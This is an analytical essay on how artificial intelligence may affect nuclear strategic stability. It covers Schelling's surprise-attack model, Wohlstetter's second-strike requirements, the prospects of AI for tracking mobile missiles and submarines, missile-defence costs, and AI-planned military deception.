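# How AI changes the hard problems of strategic stability, escalation and force management

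## What earlier military technologies taught, and why AI is compared with them

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states don't feel they must start or escalate a war because waiting would be dangerous. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, after some of them concluded that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to keep a country safe. A government also needed weapons that could survive an attack, warning it could trust, and firm control over forces kept ready day and night. Many analysts now argue that artificial intelligence (AI), defined broadly as computer systems that do work ordinarily requiring human intelligence, will bring these problems back over the next ten or fifteen years.

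Escalation means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when one side crosses a line that nobody intended to cross. Force management means deciding which forces to keep and in what numbers, who may order their use, and how to keep them ready, safe and trained. In practice, these decisions are hard to separate from stability. A government that fears its missiles could be destroyed may keep them ready to fire within minutes, which makes them harder to keep safe and a mistaken launch more likely in a crisis.

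### The fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of the fear of waiting. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through each side's fear of what the other fears. In the book version, Schelling (1980) starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

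The model needs only a few quantities, and a simplified form of it goes like this. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and falling victim to one −*h*. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the rival will attack even when it has no good reason to, whether from irrationality, a hidden preference for war or an accident. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*. Waiting is the better choice as long as

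*p* < 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5, as in Schelling's example, each side can tolerate any probability below 0.5 that the other will attack. When *h* is 0.9, that limit falls to 0.1.

Schelling's first model does not produce a spiral of fear. If two calculating players both know *p*, both attack if *p* is over the limit for either of them, and otherwise both abstain. Their fear of each other's fear does not change the result. Schelling found the source of the spiral in the warning system. Operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, rules that make one error rarer make the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its operators to treat doubtful signals as planes. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival a sound reason to give its own operators the same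 instruction. Both can end up on a hair trigger that neither wants, even though each has behaved sensibly.

The solution is to make surprise attacks less likely to succeed. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the limit becomes 1 − *Qh*, so lowering *Q* on both sides allows them to be more suspicious of each other without going to war. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that a government may gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system.

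Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, thought that real forces did not offer that kind of protection. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the common belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete American bombers carrying ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale, even if the ten stood at separate points in extraordinarily strong shelters.

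Deterrence therefore depended on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Wohlstetter set out six hurdles, all of which a weapon had to clear to provide it. The weapon had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, and it had to survive the attack. Leaders had to be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapon then needed enough fuel to reach enemy territory, and it had to pass the air defences and destroy its target despite shelters. Schelling likewise judged a force by what would survive an attack, noting that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of surviving.

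A nuclear force must do more than survive an attack. Its weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that serve one demand weaken the other. Dispersing weapons and loosening central control protects a force against a strike on its leadership, but Wohlstetter warned that it also raises the risk of accidents. Locks and extra approvals reduce that risk, but they give an enemy more points at which to block a genuine order. The same dilemma arises in warning systems, as Schelling's example of planes and seagulls shows.

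### Bombers, submarines and warning computers

American bombers of the late 1940s needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet targets. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, those bases gradually became a weakness. Wohlstetter estimated that Soviet forces could deliver roughly 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as at intercontinental range, and with far less warning. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many of the bombers home and use the foreign airfields mainly for refuelling.

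That remedy did not work for long, because ballistic missiles could also reach the home bases, and cheaply. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a single intercontinental missile costing about sixteen million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the exchange favoured the attacker by at least ten to one, so buying more bombers would not solve the problem. He also thought little of the public answer to Soviet rockets, which was to station American Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, because they were within easy reach of a Soviet first strike and took a long time to prepare for launch.

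A more durable remedy was Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that the Air Force buried in dispersed silos and first put on alert in 1962, thirteen years after the Soviet test. But fixed silos were still exposed to a first strike. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, points out that the United States adopted a launch-on-warning posture for this reason. The posture protects the missiles by allowing leaders to fire them before the incoming warheads land, but it leaves everyone involved less time to decide.

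Missiles also made control harder. Commanders could send a bomber towards its target on mere suspicion of an attack, with orders to turn back unless told to go on, a procedure the Air Force called "fail-safe". Nobody could reliably recall a missile. Wohlstetter expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing one, and so to decide more slowly. That is reassuring only if the missiles can survive an attack while leaders decide.

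Submarines came closest to solving the survival problem. The US Navy sent the first one armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in 1960, and a hidden, moving launcher was hard to destroy. But Wohlstetter had already seen that an enemy could jam long-distance signals to the submarine or destroy the stations that sent them. The Navy's remedies included relay aircraft, introduced during the 1960s, and an extremely-low-frequency transmitter that could reach submarines at depth but was not fully operational until 1989. In the meantime the Navy largely chose "always" in the always/never dilemma. Throughout the Cold War, an American submarine's crew could physically fire its missiles without a code from shore.

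Wohlstetter criticized the Polaris missile for its small payload and poor accuracy. By Schelling's reasoning, these were virtues, because a weapon that can devastate cities but cannot hit the other side's missiles gives its owner no reason to strike first. A technical improvement, including better software, can therefore make the strategic balance less stable.

Computerised warning had no comparably clean remedy. The US Air Force opened its first computerised air-defence centre in 1958, and the most serious run of false alarms came more than two decades later, between 1979 and 1983. Trinkunas and Lin retell an earlier case from the political scientist Scott Sagan. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alerts across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war, and an officer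 recognised the mistake before interceptors with nuclear weapons took off. In such cases, a person with the authority and time to doubt the machine usually prevented disaster. Trinkunas and Lin think that hardwired sensors, separate from other networks and with human operators, served well enough throughout the Cold War and arguably need no improvement.

### Where AI enters

AI affects these problems first through perception. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, singles out the tracking of mobile targets, including submarines, aircraft and many missiles, whose safety depends on moving and hiding. He compares the method to car insurance, where an insurer's phone app records location, speed and braking. Each data point reveals little, but the company can tell from the accumulated pattern whether the policyholder or a teenage child is driving. Military analysts hope to find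 mobile targets in the same way by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and drone footage. In Schelling's terms, success would raise *Q*, the chance that a first strike works. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI can equally help the side that hides, for example by guiding underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine.

Militaries are also adopting decision-support systems for planning. This software assesses a situation or proposes options while a person decides. It might help leaders pick out a real signal in a confused crisis, but it might also mislead them, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Trinkunas and Lin note that developers may have to fill the gap with invented data from simulations and wargames. A leader who trusts the result too readily shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's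 output when one's own evidence or training should prompt doubt. The seagull case involved the same kind of error, but a decision-support system could make the mistaken report more persuasive.

Autonomous control affects force management most directly. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, observed that a commander can tell a human crew to defend a territorial claim without starting a war and expect them to understand. It judged that no machine at the time could follow such broad guidance. Language models have since become much better at interpreting loose instructions, which weakens that form of the objection. Two related worries have weakened less. Commanders cannot foresee every situation an autonomous vehicle will meet in disputed waters, and machines on opposing sides may interact faster than anyone can intervene.

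The last route, faster research, has no close Cold War parallel. Laboratories had always produced surprises, but slowly enough for navies and air forces to more or less adjust. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considers what happens if that pace changes. Laird (2026), in a commentary of the same title, summarises one of its scenarios, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have detection methods that nobody had expected before the end of the century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and operate them into the 2080s, but advances in detection would have made their design assumptions out of date before the last of them first deployed.

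The scenario rests on fairly generous assumptions. A discovery in sensing would still have to be turned into equipment that works at sea and is deployed in large numbers, and faster research would also help the designers of quieter submarines. Even so, the time needed to respond is the most worrying part of the comparison. The remedies described above took anywhere from a few years to three decades, and some later lost their effectiveness. Laird reports that Pruet and colleagues themselves recall that stable deterrence in the early Cold War took decades of work, new disciplines, close collaboration between politicians and technical experts, and a good deal of luck. If threats develop faster but institutions don't adapt faster, even a familiar kind of problem could become unmanageable.

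### A technology that nobody can count

The main objection to comparing AI with earlier military technologies is that AI is not a weapon. CNAS likens it to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than discrete technologies such as missiles or aircraft. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares it to electricity, which armed forces build into many other things. A general-purpose technology has no single military effect. The same methods may sort spare parts, guide a drone and search satellite images for missile launchers.

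AI also differs from nuclear technology in its origins. At a workshop on AI and nuclear weapons reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), participants stressed that states developed nuclear technology and kept it under tight control, whereas private firms with commercial aims drive most AI research. Pruet and colleagues, cited by Laird, estimate that private spending on AI development may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Governments will get much of the benefit but won't set the timetable. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, whereas Schelling's example of the burglar and the householder involves only two parties.

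AI capabilities are also harder to observe than nuclear ones. The Modern War Institute essay describes how American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. No such filter can detect when a rival's software passes an important threshold. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone looks the same before and after an update that changes what it can do. Large data centres are visible and might one day serve as a rough proxy for AI capability, though Laird notes that no one has established measures of national computing capacity comparable to those for nuclear stockpiles.

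This difference is real, but less could be counted during the Cold War than people now tend to remember. Schelling saw in 1958 that no inspector could check the most dangerous quantity in his model, the readiness to treat doubtful evidence as an attack, because it depended on how long officers would wait to be sure. He therefore expected governments to negotiate over things they could see, such as the design of forces and alert systems. With AI, more of what matters is hidden, so the objection weakens the old remedies more than the diagnosis. The condition *p* < 1 − *h* is the same whether a missile, a submarine or a computer program has changed the odds, but a remedy that relies on counting works poorly when there is little to count.

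### Three views of the comparison

Trinkunas and Lin make the clearest case for continuity with earlier military technologies. They write that today's technologies, including cyberweapons, satellites and advanced conventional missiles as well as AI, have reopened the arguments about stability that airpower and then nuclear weapons set off in the twentieth century. They expect these technologies to create incentives for preemption (striking because the enemy seems about to strike), spread to more states, and worsen decisions under pressure. Governments that fear for their forces might adopt launch on warning or give local commanders the authority to fire, which would make matters worse. The roundtable's contributors are pessimistic about the short and medium term, although Trinkunas and Lin also describe ways the same technologies could favour the defender.

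Bracken only partly fits this group. He expects international security to become "intrinsically more dangerous" over the next fifteen years and thinks AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces and strategy. But he also thinks the old problems will return alongside new ones, and that the recognised dangers of the Cold War are a poor guide to today's dangers, which governments will have to discover as they go.

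Others think the alarm goes beyond the evidence. Lonergan sees "a great deal of hype", especially among technologists, about what military AI will do to deterrence. She argues that the effects will vary because "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover several things, but she does not conclude that the effects will be small. For example, speed can make a threat to retaliate more credible, because the target cannot get out of the way in time. But deterrence also requires assuring a rival that it will not be harmed if it behaves, and an attack too fast to halt makes that assurance harder to believe. Lonergan also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve deception enough to keep nuclear forces hidden and deterrence intact.

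The history of weapons forecasting gives the sceptics some support. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims about the cost, performance and delivery dates of missiles and aircraft, and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. But missiles still transformed strategy, and a decision-maker who had dismissed them because of the bad forecasts would have made a worse mistake than the forecasters did.

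A third group finds the comparison with weapons too narrow. Pruet and colleagues argue that the most significant changes will come from how AI strengthens or threatens the main functions of statecraft. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, speaks of a capability that reshapes "the underlying mechanics of national power". The precedents, in Laird's summary, are the marine chronometer, which let navies operate effectively in waters where they had been helpless, and the electric telegraph, which sped up command. AI might have a similar effect by turning computing capacity into a strategic resource like oil, or by rediscovering guarded technical secrets without theft. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the importance of its product, so the argument should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason.

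If that group is right, the gravest danger may be a lead in AI large enough to give its holder a decisive advantage over every rival. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, disputed this in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They argued that AI can't give anyone total dominance as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike, however much it adds to wealth or conventional strength. Their argument holds only while enough submarines and mobile missiles stay hidden to clear Wohlstetter's second hurdle.

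## Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. To take away a rival's second-strike capability, such an attack must leave too little behind for a devastating reply, so finding some of the rival's missiles is not enough. Strategists call an attack that achieves this a disarming strike or, if it works perfectly, a "splendid first strike". In Schelling's model, AI matters here to the extent that it raises *Q*, the chance that a surprise attack succeeds.

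To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to detect an object, classify it as a real launcher, locate it precisely enough to hit, and track it until a weapon arrives. The data have to reach the weapons in time, the weapons have to work, and defences have to intercept whatever the enemy still fires. AI helps most with tasks that involve sorting information, and least with those that require something to travel through water, air or space.

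| Link | Where AI helps | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks faint signals out of noisy data | Sensor coverage; water blocks radar and most light |
| Classify | Compares images or sounds with known examples | Scarce examples; decoys |
| Locate | Combines readings from several sensors | Spacing and accuracy of the sensors |
| Track | Predicts routes and hands targets from sensor to sensor | Gaps in coverage; endurance of drones |
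| Pass the data on | Compresses reports and sets priorities | Jamming; poor communication under water |
| Strike | Plans and retimes a large attack | Flight time; number of weapons |
| Intercept survivors | Separates warheads from decoys faster | Number and position of interceptors |

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a defender has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is

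0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and on average one launcher survives. With a probability of 0.9, ten survive on average, and the chance of a clean sweep falls to about one in 38,000. An attacker that wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100 would need a success rate of roughly 99.95 per cent against each.

Those rates are for the whole chain up to the strike, so each link must succeed even more often. If six links each work 99 per cent of the time, about six launchers survive. A large improvement in one link also helps less than might be expected. If AI raises the detection rate from 50 to 99 per cent while the other five links stay at 95, the overall rate roughly doubles, from 39 to 77 per cent, but 23 launchers still survive.

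Real failures are seldom independent. Suppose the attacker uses the same recognition software against every launcher. With probability 0.95 the software works, and each launcher is lost with probability 0.999. With probability 0.05 the defender has found a way to fool it, perhaps with a new kind of camouflage, and each launcher is lost with probability 0.82. The average is still 0.99, and the expected number of survivors is still one. But the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 37 to 86 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the software is fooled and about 18 launchers survive to fire back.

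Shared software could therefore make a first strike more appealing to leaders who take risks and less appealing to cautious ones. The defender's forces can also share weaknesses, such as a noisy pump in every submarine of a class, which is a good reason to keep several kinds of launcher.

An attacker would struggle to learn which of these situations it was in. It can test a radar or a missile, but it can't rehearse a simultaneous attack on every launcher and submarine its rival owns. Tests of the parts might reveal the average success rate but miss the shared fault.

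The number of submarines or missile launchers that must survive a first strike to deter it depends on what they carry and how much loss the attacker would accept. A leader already at war might risk losing a city or two, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Analysts disagree about how close an attacker with much better AI could get to these rates. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Pimpale (2026) thinks that a state with a large lead could get close enough by the mid-2030s, because cost has been a bigger obstacle to a disarming strike than physics, and AI could lower that cost. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy considered each kind of nuclear force in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast and concluded that AI probably won't break deterrence, though it may well set off an arms race.

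### Launchers on the road

Fixed silos are not hidden, so AI has little to find there. They depend on hardening, numbers and launch on warning. Russia and China also carry some nuclear missiles on large trucks, which depend on hiding.

The trucks that carry mobile missiles mostly stay in garrison in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in a surprise attack they would be at known locations, along with bombers at their airfields and most submarines in port. The attacker has to track the trucks only once the defender has raised its alert and sent them out. In a crisis, a government that fears a surprise attack therefore has a reason to disperse its launchers early, and its rival may read the dispersal as preparation for war.

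A launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could, 30 minutes after a satellite detects it, be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified models, the attacker then bombards the whole search area with nuclear weapons. If each warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering the area takes at least 100 warheads, and covering the areas for 100 launchers would take 10,000. The 3-kilometre radius is illustrative, since the real one depends on the size of the bomb and the sturdiness of the launcher.

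No state has that many. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 5,500 warheads, the United States about 5,200 and China about 600. The Russian and American totals include weapons in storage and retired ones awaiting dismantlement, so the number ready for use is much smaller.

However, the search area shrinks with the square of the delay, so AI could make a large difference by shortening it. If only ten minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the circle covers about 314 square kilometres and the attacker needs about eleven warheads for each launcher. Roads also help the attacker. After half an hour, a truck that has to stay on one highway can be anywhere along a 60-kilometre stretch, which ten warheads would cover.

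AI can cut the time analysts spend on the images from hours to seconds, but it doesn't shorten the missile's flight. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale expects an attacker to use submarines close to the coast, whose missiles could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes on a low trajectory. Even if the attacker tracked the truck perfectly until launch, the truck would still have those ten minutes to move. The missile could then miss unless it could accept a new aim point in flight or the truck was standing still.

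The most promising sensor for this work is synthetic aperture radar. A satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves and combines the echoes as though a much larger antenna had received them. This gives a sharp picture even at night and through cloud, which drivers have relied on for cover. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place quickly, so continuous coverage takes a large constellation. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

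Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that drones could watch mobile launchers persistently while software combines their data with data from other sensors in nearly real time. That seems plausible against a state with weak air defences, but over the interior of Russia or China, a slow drone would have to survive air defences long enough to be useful.

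Combining sensors matters because launchers are rare among ordinary traffic. Suppose there are 100 launchers and 99,900 other large vehicles on the roads, and software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. One pass gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Checking those alarms with a second sensor that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes leaves 98 correct alarms and about ten false ones. AI is well suited to combining sensor data in this way, as Winter-Levy concedes. American agencies probably collect more data than their analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them for a training set.

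Good decoys undermine the method because they are built to fool both sensors. If the defender adds 400 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, the list of targets grows from 100 to 500. At eleven warheads per target, the attack needs 5,500 warheads, more than the American stockpile.

Lalwani also mentions cheaper measures, including netting over roads and short moves timed to avoid observation. In a crisis, the defender might also destroy some of the satellites, which would be far more provocative. Many of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. A state could keep its deterrent with engineering little changed since the Cold War, if it starts soon enough and builds enough.

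I still expect AI to make mobile launchers more vulnerable, especially for a country with few of them and a sparse road network. The defender has to keep paying for decoys, tunnels and movement, and a government that falls behind for a few years could leave its launchers exposed without realising it.

### Submarines at sea

Missile submarines are much harder to find. The search covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and modern nuclear-powered boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

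Radar doesn't work through seawater, so navies mostly listen. Whether they hear anything depends on a simple balance, which engineers measure in decibels:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold.

The source level is the noise the submarine makes, and the transmission loss is how much of that noise is lost on the way to the microphone. Array gain is the benefit of combining many microphones. A navy can expect to detect the submarine when the total is above zero. AI mainly lowers the detection threshold, the margin by which a signal has to stand out before the system recognises it.

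In the simplest case, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, an improvement of 3 decibels increases the detection range by about 41 per cent and doubles the area one sensor can watch. But the gain disappears if the submarine becomes 3 decibels quieter or background noise rises by a similar amount. Winter-Levy notes that submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier.

This fits the main finding of *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), a study of the technologies that supposedly threaten missile submarines. Sanchez found that only one of them, AI processing of passive sonar, improved detection, and calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

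Pimpale relies on other sensors. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites carrying lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might find even a stationary boat within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. If Sanchez is right, neither will help much, and there are physical reasons to agree. Suppose clear ocean water removes 3 per cent of a light pulse per metre. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and 200 metres back would keep about five millionths of its strength, even if the hull reflected all the light that reached it. In murkier coastal water, almost none of the pulse would return.

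Magnetic sensors have a similar problem. A steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance fades with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor about eight times as sensitive. Software can remove interference and get more out of a weak reading, but it can't do much once the signal is too weak to distinguish from the noise.

The US Navy tested AI sonar in July 2026 during Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational exercise near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes how helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that transmit sound by radio, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets. When a sound was new to the system, operators on the ground labelled the recording, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the aircraft. Lockheed says that each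 retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before.

The trial was impressive mainly for how quickly the software learned. A submarine that changes its sound, or one that nobody has recorded before, would have less of an advantage if the fleet could update its software within minutes. But Peck's report gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and its performance figures come from the manufacturer. The helicopters also had to be close enough to drop their buoys in the right stretch of water. The exercise therefore tested classification and data sharing over a small area. It didn't test searching an ocean or tracking a whole fleet at once, which a disarming strike would require.

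An attacker can greatly narrow the search by waiting where submarines have to pass. Soviet submarines had to go through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often quite good at following them. Horowitz thinks sensors placed in advance at such chokepoints could give early or even real-time warning that a submarine is passing. American submarines face less of this danger because they have direct access to two oceans.

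China's position is closer to the old Soviet one. *RADM Brookes Testimony* (2026) reports that Chinese military academics worry about layered American surveillance of Chinese submarines leaving port. China is also building a network of sensors in the air, on the surface and on the seabed. *Andrew Erickson Statement for the Record* (2026) describes a detection system taking shape inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. China's capabilities are much more limited beyond the chain. China may therefore become able to protect its submarines near home long before it can threaten American ones in the open Pacific.

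A submarine detected at a chokepoint will be lost again unless something follows it. At 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square kilometres half an hour after contact is lost, which is small compared with the area a truck could reach in that time. After a full day, the area is about 180,000 square kilometres. Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously.

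Underwater drones are slow, run out of energy and can't easily report what they find. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and a drone that sends loud acoustic signals reveals its position. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says "basic problems of physics" limit how far and how fast these drones can travel and how much they can communicate. In the United States, Boeing's very large Orca drone is about five years late, and Manta Ray, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, may need another decade to become operational. China has paraded two very large underwater drones, but Jones says outsiders can't tell whether they work. Ukraine used an underwater drone to attack a Russian submarine in December 2025, but the submarine was in port.

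Covering the open ocean with sensors instead is hard because it would take so many. If each sensor could hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, 30 million square kilometres of ocean would need about 95,000 of them, without allowing for gaps or breakdowns. If the range were 3 kilometres, it would need more than a million. Many would have to sit in waters where the enemy could remove them or cause false detections by playing recordings of submarines.

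According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and David Victor make the wider argument in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that physics sharply restricts undersea "kill webs" (networks that link many sensors and weapons) and that stealth will matter more than connectivity. The Brookings report does qualify its claim that the sea is far from transparent with the words "for now".

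The engineer David Stupples thinks AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, Asia Times reported. Some Chinese articles have put an enemy submarine's chance of surviving against an AI-assisted system as low as 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that such a result would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. The Hoover Institution expects underwater drones and quantum sensors to matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s, if at all, and expects the contest between hiding and detection to continue for decades.

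An enemy may be able to find one submarine in well-guarded waters while the fleet as a whole remains safe. If a navy has five missile submarines on patrol and an enemy system leaves each a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, there is still a 23 per cent chance that at least one survives. Even this calculation assumes that the optimistic Chinese figure applies to every submarine at the same time, whatever ocean it is in.

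### Missile defence and the price of a lead

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike by intercepting the few missiles the enemy still fires. Existing American defences couldn't do this against a major power. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the United States fires four at each warhead, and they succeed or fail independently, it has about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. At that rate it can engage only eleven warheads, with a 37 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A single surviving submarine could fire many more than eleven.

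AI could help to predict missile trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. It might also help to design lighter interceptors. But Winter-Levy doubts that a defender would have reliable data on the enemy's decoys, since the enemy can disguise them during tests or show observers misleading examples. Attackers can also change direction, fire more missiles or choose another means of delivery. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that interceptors in space could not stop. In July 2026 President Vladimir Putin said that the work had reached its "final stage".

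Pimpale's answer is to put perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number is so large because most of them would be over the wrong part of the earth when an attack began. The idea resembles Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that the government abandoned because of its cost. The United States is now pursuing space-based interceptors again under the name Golden Dome.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence wins. The cost of 100,000 interceptors would fall from $1 trillion to $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford.

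But that example assumes a hundredfold reduction, while the article's main forecast is that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The defender could then match the attacker dollar for dollar, which would be a remarkable change, but cheap decoys would give the advantage back to the attacker.

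Even a tenfold cut in cost would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is intellectual work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest is production, including materials and physical labour, and AI would also have to cut that by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to bring the total down to a tenth. Some further savings are likely because mass production lowers unit costs. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

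The software part of the forecast, however, already looks cautious. In the longer essay, Pimpale expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, and by late 2026 the best models often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI also speeds up research into weapons and sensors, some of the limits above may change. Experiments, factories and launches would still take time, and Pimpale acknowledges that experiments eventually limit how fast research can go.

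The two sides may differ most over timing. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability, and could improve its weapons faster than its rival could respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect the rival to notice and react, as nuclear powers have done for 80 years. A hundred thousand interceptors would be hard to miss, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something else, such as data centres. Lalwani concedes that very rapid progress in AI "could really change the calculus". I find Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case stronger for the next decade, because the attacker has to solve every part of the problem while the defender needs to solve only one. Their case would be weaker if a rival's leaders dismissed the danger for several years.

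An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks are the most plausible threat to command systems, and would be most useful for buying time for attacks with other weapons. But an intruder can't test malicious software on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender could mistake the intrusion for the start of a first strike.

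### AI on the side of the hider

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the RAND Corporation, includes hiding versus finding as one of its four competitions. It considers both sides, while most discussion of AI and hidden forces concentrates on the finder. Its conclusions favour the hider more than the usual picture of a transparent battlefield suggests.

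The key idea is a "fog of war machine", an AI system that plans deception. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains that such a system might direct swarms of decoys, move real forces when satellites are out of view, generate false radio traffic and reveal a few real units at moments chosen to confuse the enemy further. Commanders have used all these tricks before, but usually for a single operation and with a few talented people, whereas software could use them continuously. The RAND analysts Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal had proposed the idea in War on the Rocks in 2019. They also suggested that a deceiver could add false artefacts to its genuine signals, so that the enemy would have no clean examples to learn from.

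According to the RAND team, more computing power won't settle the matter because combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly as the number of objects grows. If two sensors each report ten objects, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair the reports one to one. A third sensor also reporting ten raises the number to about 13 trillion.

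The NP-hardness half of RAND's argument deserves some caution, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and engineers routinely solve many NP-hard problems well enough with approximations. To benefit from it, a hider has to keep producing hard cases deliberately. The simpler half, that AI cannot analyse information the sensors never collected, however intelligent it is, seems more secure to me.

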